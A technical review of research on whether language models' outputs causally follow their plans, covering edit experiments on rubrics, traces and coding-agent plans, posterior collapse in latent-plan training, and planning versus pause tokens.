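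### How often the decision followed the edit

On RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points. On TabFact it was only about 7, but models were consistent with their own queries in only 29% of cases there, which left little room for a gap. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that they followed edited queries much more reliably. Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on this task because it scored zero on both measures.

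Dividing $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ by $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ removes this effect and gives the share of initially consistent cases in which the model also followed the edit. Scores averaged over all twelve models give ratios of roughly 75% on TabFact, 72% on RiceChem, 65% on AVeriTeC and 49% on CRUXEval. The edits clearly had an effect, but on CRUXEval changing a value in the trace led to the implied output only about half the time, even when the model had looked consistent before the edit.

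The results for the Qwen 3 models show how differently the tasks respond to scale. "Followed" is the ratio just described.

| Parameters | RiceChem $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ | RiceChem $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ | Followed | CRUXEval $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ | CRUXEval $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 39% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 4B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 74% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 33% |
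| 8B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 41% |
| 32B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 36% |
| 235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 84% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 22% |

On RiceChem, the larger models mostly followed the edited rubric. On CRUXEval, the largest model was the most consistent before the edit but among the least responsive to it. Somov and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model has another way to reach the answer. A chemistry answer is hard to grade without adding up the rubric, which larger models do better. But a model can work out a program's output directly from the code. For example, if a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, then for an input of 3 the trace records an intermediate value of 4 and the output is 8. If the experimenter changes the 4 to a 7, the required output becomes 14, but a model that works from the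 code alone will still answer 8.

This explanation fits the Qwen models well. It fits the Llama models less well, because their $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ on CRUXEval rose with size, from 0.14 at 3 billion parameters to 0.22 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 70 billion. A larger model may gain the ability both to bypass the trace and to use it, and its training presumably affects which it does.

In AVeriTeC, the models can also judge claims directly from the evidence. They judged 82% of the claims correctly on average without a checklist, compared with about 60% when they had to fill one in first, so the checklist is largely unnecessary for this task.

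The models also tended to follow errors introduced into a plan more often than corrections to it. This held for most models on RiceChem, TabFact and CRUXEval, while the two rates were closer on AVeriTeC. This is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model by correcting its plans, as a doctor might with a diagnostic checklist.

Part of the difference may come from how the cases were chosen. A case was corrected only if the model had got the structure wrong, so the corrected cases were harder for the model. A correction can also change several entries at once. A fairer comparison would match the cases for difficulty and the edits for size.

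### A tool, stronger prompts and preference training

A model might use the edited rubric but still fail the test because it adds the rubric up incorrectly. To remove this source of error, Somov and colleagues moved the rule $C$ into an external tool. The model had to pass the rubric, query or trace to the tool, and the tool's output counted as the model's decision. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 3 points. Some small models still had trouble copying the rubric into the tool call, and Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on RiceChem.

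In general, the paper attributes most of the gap to the difficulty of applying the rule. For CRUXEval, however, it concludes that the larger models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool blocked this shortcut. The experiment can't really distinguish between these explanations, because the tool removes both the arithmetic and the shortcut. It also replaces the original question with an easier one. Copying an edited rubric into a tool call shows that a model can copy, which is useful to an engineer but is weak evidence of how the model would decide by itself.

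Models followed the structure more closely with the tool, but their average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Without the tool, a model that wrote a faulty query could still give the right verdict from the table, but with it the faulty query determined the verdict.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. One version of the prompt told the model that somebody might have altered the structure and that it should prefer the structure in any conflict. A more forceful version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". With that version, $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem, fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC and stayed at 0.30 on CRUXEval.

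The paper calls the improvements limited, which seems too pessimistic for some of the larger models. On AVeriTeC, the same prompt raised Qwen-3 32B from 0.50 to 0.76 and Llama-3.1 70B from 0.59 to 0.75. These models could evidently follow an edited checklist once the prompt made clear it took priority. The largest Qwen model fell from 0.10 to 0.01. Its accuracy also fell to zero. With only two verdicts to choose from, this probably means its answers were no longer in the expected format.

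The third remedy was preference training. The experimenters trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer responses that followed an edit to the structure over responses that kept the old decision. For Qwen-3 8B, $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B improved from 0.22 to 0.34 on CRUXEval, but its results there varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 0.14) that the gain is uncertain.

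On AVeriTeC, the same training raised Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its $F_{\mathrm{ID}}$ from 0.72 to 0.93, while $F_{\mathrm{Strong}}$ fell from 0.31 to 0.29. The model became better at the task and at writing checklists that matched its verdicts, but no more responsive when a person edits a checklist. Measuring only accuracy and agreement would have missed this.

### Shuffled plans and repeated stories

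Two older experiments tested plans for short texts, where no rule $C$ fixes the right answer.

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2021), in *Plan-then-Generate*, built a system that describes a table's contents in a sentence. A planner lists the table's fields in the order the sentence should mention them. A writer, based on a language model far smaller than today's, then generates the sentence from the table and the list. Training rewarded the writer for following the planned order.

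The researchers then shuffled the planner's lists and had the system write five new sentences for each table. Three people rated how accurately the sentences for 200 tables followed their plans, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.742 with the original plans and 1.552 with the shuffled ones, compared with 1.753 for human-written reference sentences. Shuffling hardly changed the sentences' fluency or their accuracy to the source.

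A second measure, Self-BLEU, counts the overlap in wording between the five outputs for the same table. It fell from 100, meaning identical sentences, to about 26. The fall would be just as large if the shuffled plans had produced unrelated changes, so it is less informative than the ratings, which show that the sentences mostly changed as predicted.

One table described a college football team's 13–0 win over Texas Western in the 1956 Sun Bowl. When the plan put the date and the result before the team, the generated sentence followed that order. Another plan put the opponent first and the team last. The generated sentence still began with the team, as is usual, then followed the planned order and named the team again at the end. Su and colleagues suggest that such orders were rare in training.

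The researchers also replaced the planner's list with an oracle plan extracted from the human-written sentence. The structure of the output then matched that sentence more closely, scoring 80 out of 100 instead of 62. The writer clearly depended on its plan, at least for the order of a handful of facts.

*Little Red Riding Hood Goes Around the Globe* (Razumovskaia, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result. The researchers wrote English plans for children's stories and had models turn them into stories in German, Russian and Italian. Each story had its own plan and the rest of the instructions stayed the same, so comparing stories is like testing the effect of replacing the whole plan, although the researchers didn't edit individual plans.

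One of the models, mT5, mostly wrote the same story whatever the plan. On average, 82% of its three-word sequences recurred in its other stories, compared with 7% in the human-written stories and 16.5% for the larger PaLM model when its plans set out a conflict and its resolution. Human judges scored mT5 0.00 for relevance to the plan and PaLM 0.59. They also rated mT5 the most fluent of all the systems and found its stories as coherent as PaLM's, so a reader who saw a single story without its plan would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

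The comparison isn't a fair test of the two models. The researchers had fine-tuned mT5 for 500 steps on only three plans and stories per language, so it may have memorised a story. PaLM had the three examples in its prompt and was not fine-tuned. The result shows how completely a model's text can fail to depend on its plan, but it is poor evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

Interactive systems soon let users edit plans. In *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023), the plan for a summary is a list of questions, usually with answers, and a user can delete questions or, in one version, add new ones. When asked why the sky is blue, the system began its plan with a question and answer that wrongly implied that molecules in the air scatter light more than the Sun does. When the user removed that question and answer, the new summary left out the error. The paper gives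 examples of such edits but leaves quantitative testing to future work. Deletion is also the easiest edit to follow, since the model only has to leave something out.

### Edited plans for coding agents

In their report on plan-following, Liu and colleagues ran a large edit test on software agents that used newer models. They edited the standard bug-fixing plan in the agents' instructions in several ways. The 21,120 runs covered four models and eight versions of the plan, including one with no plan. The results include all four outcomes of an edit test.

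When the researchers removed the step of reproducing the bug with a test from the plan, the two DeepSeek models almost never carried it out, as the edit implied, but they also seldom reproduced bugs when they had no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept writing reproduction tests, but less consistently than when they had no plan, so the edit had some of the predicted effect. Without the no-plan runs for comparison, these two models would have seemed to ignore the edit entirely.

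Under another edit, the agents were to run the project's existing tests at the very start and again at the end. GPT-5 mini did both. Devstral-small ran them only after reading the code, partly returning to its usual order. DeepSeek-V3 often got sidetracked setting up the test environment, and skipped or reordered other steps that the edit had not changed.

The clearest unrelated change occurred when the researchers added a final step in which the agent summarises its work. This should not have affected how an agent finds or fixes a bug, and it had very little effect on three of the models. But DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands on 413 of the 497 problems. Removing the reproduction step caused the same errors on 349. Someone who measured only whether the runs changed would have concluded that this model was extremely sensitive to its plan.

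These agents followed a plan that someone else had written, the same one for every bug, so the experiment partly tests how well they follow instructions. A model may give more weight to a plan it has just written for the problem at hand, or less, since its own plan doesn't carry the authority of the user's instructions.

### Editing an outline for prose

A similar experiment on essays or stories needs edits that people would actually make. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, collected 24,291 sets of related story prompts from public chatbot logs and classified how users had revised them. The users edited prompts rather than outlines, but their changes are a good source of test cases. They changed the plot, swapped characters, or moved the story to a different setting. The classifier found only about 800 edits that moved a block of text without changing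 its content, compared with some 67,000 edits to the plot, so shuffling a plan tests something that users of story generators seldom do.

The experimenter can choose one of these edits, write down beforehand what it should change, and generate several texts from each version of the plan. Judges then check the texts without knowing which plan each one came from. If $I(Y)$ means that text $Y$ carries out the new item, the effect of the edit is

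$$E=\Pr[I(Y^*)]-\Pr[I(Y)]$$

Suppose that 18 of 20 essays discuss paving after the edit and 1 of 20 did so before. The effect is $0.90-0.05=0.85$. If 15 of the new essays still discuss air and noise, the model has added the new item without dropping the old one. The judges therefore need to record the removed item and the untouched items as well, or a partial return to the original plan will be mistaken for success.

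### Objections to plan editing

A model may have good reason to override an edited plan that contradicts the prompt. In the program above, the edited trace gives a value of 7 where the code gives 4, so a model that answers 8 is right about the program, even though the experimenter wanted it to follow the trace. Some of the failures on AVeriTeC probably have this cause, since the larger models improved so much when the prompt told them which source to trust. But it can't explain all the failures, because models followed corrections less often than other edits, and a corrected structure agrees with the input. For open-ended text, the simplest control is to make only edits that the request allows. For example, paving is a reasonable topic for the high-street essay, and shuffling the facts about a football match doesn't contradict the table.

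A user who replaces a plan item needs to know if the model rejects the replacement, even when the rejection is sensible. The scoring should therefore distinguish cases where the model objects openly from cases where it returns to the original item without saying so.

An edit can also make a plan inconsistent. If the third item of the outline had read "how cleaner air helps people who cannot walk far", it would make little sense once the item on air was deleted. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that people who revised plans for groups of cooperating agents had to make sure their changes didn't break the dependencies between steps. Better editing tools reduced the effort users reported but did not improve the final plans. In an edit test, the experimenter should also revise the dependent items and count those revisions as part of the edit.

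Another objection is that the model may respond to the edited plan's odd wording rather than its meaning, if the plan is something it would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this in written reasoning. Inserted sentences had small and unstable effects on a model's decisions if they were handwritten or came from another context, and larger effects if the model itself had generated them at that point. The experimenter can apply the same control to outlines by sampling many for the request and choosing, as the edited plan, one that happens to include paving and otherwise resembles the original.

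Sampled outlines can't fully replace handwritten edits, because people often edit a plan to get something the model would not have thought of, so it makes sense to test both. If the model follows sampled outlines but not handwritten ones, its text does depend on its plans, but a person can't reliably steer it by editing them. Another control is to reword an item without changing its meaning. If that alters the essay as much as the switch to paving does, the wording is responsible for the effect.

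For plan embeddings, where the edit replaces or shifts a vector, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. *VERS* (2026) included this control in an experiment on reasoning. A vector meant to introduce doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the share with a random vector was 6.5%. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that editing a vector can also have almost no effect on the words that follow, in models that reason in vectors before they switch to language.

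Finally, a model may accept the edited plan but fail to work out what follows from it. The tool experiment addresses this objection but, as explained above, also removes the shortcut. A cleaner control would give the model the edited rubric without the student's answer and ask for the grade. If the model gets the grade right only when the student's answer is absent, it can do the sum, and the student's answer must be interfering. For the essay, the experimenter could ask directly for a paragraph on what it would cost to pave the high street. If the model writes a good paragraph when asked directly but omits it when it is only listed in the outline, a lack of ability doesn't explain the omission.

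## Why training can produce a model that ignores its plan

Some of the models in the edit tests wrote nearly the same text regardless of the plan they were given. Ordinary training can produce such a model even when the code and data are correct. The objective rewards a model for predicting the text, so a model that predicts well enough without the plan gets no further reward for using it.

### A strong predictor has little use for a plan

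Suppose the training data consists of essays about closing the high street. Half support the closure, half oppose it, and they are otherwise identical. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. A model with no plan gives each verdict a probability of 1/2 at the first word that reveals it, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. From then on the verdict is in the context, so the model can predict the rest without error.

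If a planner chooses the verdict first, the planner has a loss of 0.69, because it can't predict the verdict either, and the writer, which reads the plan, has none. The total is the same as without a planner, so the objective doesn't favor the system that plans.

Real essays vary in far more ways, but a reader can also tell where they are going from the text so far. After the sentence "The shops would suffer most", a writer barely needs an outline to predict a paragraph on trade. A plan can help only where the essay could still go several ways, and the planner has to predict those choices earlier than the writer does.

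With a pretrained model, the problem exists before training on plans begins. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to split a model's answers into a choice of strategy, such as one way of sorting a list rather than another, and the working that follows from it. The model already gave suitable probabilities to whole answers without a strategy variable, so no version that used the variable could fit the answers better than one that ignored it. Standard training left the variable unused, even though the researchers could decode the strategy from the model's hidden states before this training.

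The argument is weaker for a written outline extracted from each training text. Such an outline makes the text easier to predict, and the model can read it directly, so training rewards using it. But the reward is small wherever the preceding text already gives the same information.

### The evidence lower bound

Most texts come without plans, so researchers often treat the plan as a latent variable, meaning one that the system has to infer. With $c$ for the input, $z$ for the plan and $y$ for the text, the probability of a text is a sum over every possible plan:

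$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p(y\mid z,c)$$

This sum is usually far too long to compute. If a plan is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10^{20}$ plans. Training therefore adds an inference network, $q(z\mid y,c)$, which reads the finished text and estimates which plan could have led to it. The system then maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of the text:

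$$\log p(y\mid c)\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid z,c)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction term}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\big)}_{\text{KL term}}$$

The reconstruction term measures how well the writer predicts the text when given a plan from the inference network. The KL term measures how far the inference network's estimate, which uses the text, departs from the planner's distribution, which depends only on the input. It is zero when the two are identical. Averaged over many texts, the KL term is at least as large as the information the plans carry about the texts, so it penalizes putting information into the plan.

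The bound falls short of the true log-probability by a known amount:

$$\log p(y\mid c)-\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid y,c)\big)$$

Here $p(z\mid y,c)$ is the exact posterior, the distribution over plans that the planner and writer imply once the text is known. Altabaa and Lafferty point out that a system can therefore reach the maximum with an uninformative plan, by giving real texts a high probability and making the inference network match the exact posterior.

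A system that ignores its plan meets both conditions:

1. The writer gives the text the same probability under every plan, so $p(y\mid z,c)=p(y\mid c)$.
2. The text then provides no evidence about the plan, and the exact posterior equals the planner's distribution, $p(z\mid c)$.
3. The inference network learns to output that distribution for every text, which brings the KL term down to zero.
4. The reconstruction term equals $\log p(y\mid c)$, so the bound has no gap left.

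If a writer that ignores the plan predicts the text as well as the data allow, no system that uses its plans can score higher on average. Researchers use the term posterior collapse when training produces a writer that ignores the plan.

For the high-street essays, a plan that carries the verdict gives a reconstruction term of 0 and a KL term of 0.69. After collapse, the reconstruction term is −0.69 and the KL term is 0. The bound is −0.69 either way, but a system that uses its plan reaches this value only if the inference network and the writer match. If the network gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9 and the writer follows the verdict in the plan with a probability of 0.99, the reconstruction term is $0.9\ln 0.99+0.1\ln 0.01\approx-0.47$, the KL term is about 0.37, and the bound drops to −0.84.

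Mismatches of this kind are normal early in training. The inferred plans are still mostly noise, so using them doesn't improve the predictions of the model that writes the text, and the KL term pushes the inference network to put even less information in them.

A KL term close to zero is a warning sign that is easy to check for, but researchers can overlook it for years. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-ran a robot-control model and found that its latent variable carried almost no information at the default settings.

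### Anchor words in short stories

Collapse is easiest to see when the plan consists of words. *Narrative Text Generation with a Latent Discrete Plan* (Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2020) describes a system that receives a title, picks one "anchor word" for each sentence, and then writes the story from the title and those words. The 78,529 training stories, most of them five sentences long, were not labeled with anchor words, so an inference network proposed them. The models were recurrent networks trained from scratch, far weaker than current language models.

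The researchers varied two parts of the system. The inference network could propose either any word in the vocabulary or only words from the corresponding sentence. The text generator either could omit the anchor word or had to generate it first and then add words to its left and right. The researchers also trained a system with no plan and one that learned from keywords extracted from the stories by a standard program.

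| System | Source of anchor words in training | Writer | Perplexity | Anchor words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | Free | 17.3 | – |
| Unconstrained | Any word | Free | ≤ 17.5 | 0.0% |
| Keywords | Keyword program | Free | ≤ 28.3 | 38.8% |
| Constrained inference | Words in the sentence | Free | ≤ 21.3 | 72.9% |
| Constrained inference and writer | Words in the sentence | Must copy | ≤ 20.9 | 100.0% |

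Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 17.3 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. The last column gives the share of anchor words that appeared in their own sentences.

The unconstrained system collapsed. For the title "the new bed", its plan just repeated the word "forms", and the story, about a woman who looks at beds and sheets, never used that word. Yet its perplexity was almost the same as that of the system with no plan, and it was the lowest of the planning systems, so selecting by perplexity alone would have favored it.

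Restricting the inference network to anchor words that appear in the sentence prevents this. Two sentences with no words in common then have no anchor words in common, so the network can't output the same distribution for every text, and the KL term can't fall to zero. The loss includes a penalty for information in the plan whether or not the writer uses it, so using the plan can only lower the total loss.

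When the writer has to copy the anchor word, agreement is 100% by construction, so it doesn't show that the writer learned to build a sentence around the word. These stories were slightly less coherent than those of the free writer, which can leave out a word that no longer fits. One of them, about an exam, ends with "She was shocked and confident".

The perplexities of the planning systems are upper bounds. The researchers couldn't sum a story's probability over every possible plan, so they estimated it from 20 sampled plans, which tends to underestimate it. This hardly affects the collapsed system, because every plan gives the story nearly the same probability. The true perplexities of the other systems may be noticeably lower, so the table doesn't establish that using a plan worsens prediction by about four points.

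Human judges also saw a benefit that did not show up in perplexity. They compared the coherence of stories for 200 titles and preferred the system with constrained inference and a free writer in 36% of comparisons and the system with no plan in 29%. The rest were ties.

The share of anchor words used, like other word counts, can understate or overstate how closely a text follows its plan. One sentence with the anchor word "dismay" read "She then realized she wasn't able to attempt it", which fits the plan but counts as a failure because it lacks the word. In a story titled "the exam", the last anchor word was "passed" and the last sentence was "I passed out." This counts as a success, although "passed" in the plan probably referred to passing the exam.

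Agreement also depended on how randomly the system picked its words. Top-p sampling draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to $p$, so a higher $p$ allows less likely words. As $p$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the stories became more varied, but the share of anchor words used fell from 80% to 59% with constrained inference and a free writer, and from 43% to 29% for the system trained on keywords. Systems with free writers are therefore comparable only at the same sampling setting.

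### Plans that are often wrong

Posterior collapse can happen only if training can remove the information from the plan. *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data* avoids it by fixing the plans before training. The researchers turned each sentence in 285,310 Wikipedia articles into a vector and sorted the vectors into 1,024 clusters. The largest clusters included one for population figures, one for film and book plots, and one for sentences about where somebody was born. The planner predicted these clusters, called "writing actions", and the language model received each one's vector in its upper layers.

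The planner predicted the right cluster 24.7% of the time and ranked it 36th out of 1,024 on average, so its plans were informative but often wrong.

The researchers gave the model plans in three ways. In the fixed condition, the model received the same cluster vector for every sentence, so the plan carried no information. In the predicted condition, it received the cluster the planner chose, and in the oracle condition, it received the cluster of the sentence that actually came next. They trained a separate model under each condition and tested it under others. The table gives the perplexities for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

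| Plans in training | Tested with fixed plans | Tested with predicted plans | Tested with oracle plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 26.69 | – | 30.39 |
| Predicted | 27.89 | 25.55 | 25.08 |
| Oracle | 28.95 | 26.94 | 23.92 |

Most of the improvement from GPT-2's original perplexity of 32.89 comes from training on Wikipedia. A model trained on the same articles with an uninformative plan had a perplexity of 26.69, compared with 25.55 with predicted plans, so the predicted plans improved perplexity by 1.14 points.

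The model trained with fixed plans depended on its plan, but not usefully. It did worse when given correct plans, presumably because it had never learned what the other vectors represented.

Perplexity depended much more on the plan supplied when the model was trained on oracle plans than when it was trained on predicted ones. The model trained on oracle plans had a perplexity of 28.95 with fixed plans and 23.92 with oracle plans, a range of 5.03. For the model trained on predicted plans, the range was 2.81. OLMo 1B, a larger and newer model, showed the same pattern, with a range of 1.95 after training on oracle plans and 1.12 after training on predicted ones.

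The paper recommends training on predicted plans because they match what the model will receive in use. The numbers also support the conclusion, which the paper does not draw, that unreliable plans teach a model to rely less on its plan. Suppose a planner predicts population figures and is right one time in four. A writer model trained on these plans should, if it predicts well, expect population figures in about a quarter of such cases, while one trained on oracle plans should expect them every time. A user who edits the plan intends it as an instruction, but the model trained on predicted plans has learned to treat it as an unreliable prediction.

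The evidence for this is indirect, because perplexity depends both on how strongly the model uses a plan and on whether the plan is right. Replacing fixed plans with predicted plans helped the model trained on predicted plans slightly more than the model trained on oracle (correct) plans (2.34 points compared with 2.01). The model trained on predicted plans had learned to get the most out of imperfect plans. But replacing predicted plans with oracle plans improved it by only 0.47 points, compared with 3.02 for the model trained on oracle plans.

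*End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling* (Cornille, Mai and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by three of the same researchers and a colleague, provides more direct evidence. They trained the model on oracle and predicted plans mixed in different proportions. As the share of predicted plans rose, perplexity improved by up to about 5%, but the generated sentences matched their planned clusters less often. The researchers conclude that the model learns to rely less on the plan. Starting with oracle plans and gradually switching to predicted ones gave results similar to training on predicted plans throughout, so the early training on reliable plans had little lasting effect.

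Relying more on an imperfect planner has both benefits and costs. After training on oracle plans, GPT-2 arranged its sentence types much more like a real article, scoring 91.6 instead of 205.9 on Cornille and colleagues' perplexity over the clusters (lower is better). But oracle training worsened OLMo 1B's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text overall (0.411 against 0.563, higher is better).

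The follow-up also replaced the planner's single choice with an average of all the cluster vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This change alone lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 25.55 to 25.32. The average reflects how certain the planner's prediction is, so a writer trained on it might follow a single cluster vector more closely than the usual blend. An edit test could check this. But a blend of 1,024 clusters is much harder for a person to read than the name of one.

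Plans also helped the stronger model less, improving OLMo 1B by 3% (0.35 points) and GPT-2 by 4.3%. This is consistent with strong predictors needing a plan less, but two small models are weak evidence for a trend.

### Changing the training objective

Altabaa and Lafferty give the latent variable more credit where it can help by giving surprising tokens in an answer more weight in the reconstruction term. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability under the original model. If an answer's five tokens have surprisals of 2.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, weights proportional to surprisal give the first token 83% of the total instead of 20%. The extra weight would fall on words that commit an essay to a direction.

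They also rescale the reconstruction loss so that it averages 1 for a model that ignores the latent variable, and multiply the KL term by a number $\beta$. For the high-street essays, a plan that carries the verdict now lowers the reconstruction loss from 1 to 0 but adds $0.69\beta$ through the KL term. Using the plan therefore gives a lower total loss than ignoring it for any $\beta$ below about 1.44, whereas under the standard bound both gave the same total loss.

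On algorithmic problems with several known strategies, the latent variable came to represent the strategy, and the same value produced the same strategy on different problems. The overall distribution of the model's answers stayed nearly the same. This has to be checked separately because the new objective no longer bounds the probability of the text. The researchers had strategy labels to test against, which essays lack. Without labels, it would be hard to rule out a problem they warn about, in which the latent variable encodes wording or format rather than strategy.

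A different kind of pressure ties each part of the plan to a stretch of text. Li and Rush (2020), in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, trained systems that describe database entries, with a hidden label for each phrase to show which field it expresses. If a phrase in a training text matches a field word for word, as "coffee shop" might match the type of venue, the objective subtracts a penalty of

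$$\lambda\,\big(1-q(\text{correct label}\mid y,c)\big)$$

An inference network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 is therefore penalized by $0.7\lambda$. A version whose labels have no fixed meanings adds another penalty for using only a few of them, which discourages empty plans like "forms forms forms". The method improved on standard systems for two collections of tables without restricting the words the model could generate. But someone has to supply a rule that connects plan items to phrases. Exact matching works for a restaurant's name but would fail for "air and noise".

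### Restricting what the writer can see

Copying a plan's words into the text guarantees that the two agree, but makes the text somewhat less coherent. This method doesn't work for plan embeddings, which contain no words to copy.

Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, instead gave the writer a vector that should have been hard to ignore. An encoder first learns to turn each sentence into 8, 16 or 32 numbers, so that the sentences of a document lie along a noisy path from a starting vector $z_0$ to a final vector $z_T$. The expected position of sentence $t$ is

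$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)z_0+\frac{t}{T}\,z_T$$

GPT-2 then learns to write each sentence from the preceding text and that sentence's own vector. Training can't remove the information in the plans, because the encoder is fixed and each vector comes from the sentence the model has to predict. To write a new document, the system samples a start, an end and a path between them.

The vectors lowered perplexity surprisingly little. On how-to articles, it was 15.3 without them and 15.2 or 15.3 with them, and on recipes it fell from 7.5 to about 7. A few numbers that mainly encode a position along a path probably contain little information about a sentence's words.

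After publication, the researchers discovered that their code had never used the path when generating text and had instead repeated the starting vector for every sentence. The corrected paper tests both versions. In one test, the models had to extend conversations about finding a restaurant past their natural end, and the researchers measured how far the lengths of the speakers' turns strayed from normal. The deviation was 22% to 42% with the real path, depending on the size of the vectors, and 9% to 16% with the repeated vector. GPT-2 without any vectors deviated by 82%. In tests of whether sections came in the right order, no method did consistently better than the others.

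A vector that never changes can't guide a text from one stage to the next, so much of the improvement over GPT-2 must come from how the writer was trained. The path did affect the text, but on these conversations it made the turn lengths worse. The original evaluation measured text quality, and the good scores hid the error. A comparison with a constant plan, like the fixed condition in the Wikipedia experiments, would have exposed it because the results would have been the same.

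A more drastic solution is to stop the model from relying on the words it has already generated. The model in *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) produces its tokens in parallel from a sequence of latent vectors. Because no token can depend on the one before it, the vectors have to coordinate the whole text. The model was more stable over long sequences than an ordinary Transformer under the same conditions, but its perplexity was slightly higher.

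In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, the writer still produces one token at a time but has no access to the question. In the main version, it receives one vector for every eight tokens and has no access to earlier segments either. The writer therefore can't ignore the plan, but accuracy is much lower. On grade-school mathematics problems, a version based on Llama 1B solved 36.2% with a single attempt. The same base model solved 50.0% with written reasoning and 54.6% with CODI, a method that also reasons in vectors but doesn't separate a planner from a writer. Given 128 attempts, the planning system found at least one correct answer for 80.6% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI and 93.2% for written reasoning.

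The restricted view may not be the main reason for the low accuracy. When the researchers also gave the writer the earlier plan vectors, accuracy rose only to 38.5%, and when they added the question, it fell to 31.6%.

Eight tokens is shorter than a typical sentence, so each vector is closer to a code for the next few words than to an outline. Longer segments would make each vector more like a plan, but they made the results worse. On competition problems, written reasoning solved 16.2% at the first attempt, while the system solved 2.5% with 16 tokens per vector and 0.8% with 32.

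Since the vectors are the writer's only source of information about the problem, the text has to depend on them. But a person who edits a vector may not get the intended change. The paper reports accuracy and the variety of the outputs, and leaves tests of causal faithfulness to future work.

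## Whether plan tokens help through their content or through extra computation

Few systems with plan tokens force the model to use them, and researchers mostly judge the tokens by whether the model gives more correct answers. An improvement shows that the model follows its plans only if the tokens caused it and could have done so only by indicating what kind of step comes next.

The assumption that plan tokens help through their content is doubtful, because even a meaningless token lets the model do more computation. In a 32-layer model, six extra tokens before each step of a five-step solution add 30 positions, and therefore 960 hidden states. The model could use these to work out the next step, whatever the tokens mean.

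Some researchers add tokens to give a model extra computation. Goyal and colleagues named these pause tokens, according to *Catch Your Breath* (2025). A model can process many pause tokens in parallel, but each vector still passes through the same number of layers. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that pause tokens let models with a fixed number of layers compute functions that they otherwise could not. In their experiments, two-layer models with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which they apparently couldn't learn without the tokens.

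*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which performance fell when dots replaced written reasoning, which suggests that models need training to benefit from such filler.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) warns that "more budget helped" can be used to explain any improvement after the fact. For plan tokens, however, this explanation is testable, because if only the extra computation matters, the same number of uninformative tokens should help just as much.

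### The planning-token study

Wang and colleagues tested this prediction in their 2023 study of planning tokens. They used Phi 1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all far weaker than current models. Before training, they had to give every step in the worked solutions a token, and they tried three methods:

- **Arithmetic:** A program reads the operation off each step. A step with two operations gets two tokens.
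- **Clustering:** A language model reads the whole solution, and the researchers cluster the steps by the average of its final hidden states over each step's words.
- **Learned code:** A small network learns to compress each average into a weighted mix of a few vectors and to reconstruct the original from the mix. The step gets the token for the vector with the largest weight.

The control puts the same tokens before every step, so they can't indicate whether a step is an addition or a subtraction. The model still learns embeddings for them and gains extra positions in the same places as with the learned code. Comparing the control to a model without these tokens shows the benefit of the extra positions, along with any benefit from marking where steps begin. Comparing the learned code to the control then shows the benefit of having different tokens for different kinds of step.

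The table shows average accuracy in percent across three sets of mathematics problems and, for the Llama models, also a set of questions that require several facts.

| Tokens before each step | Phi 1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| Uninformative | 17.6 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Clustering | 17.7 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| Learned code | 17.8 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

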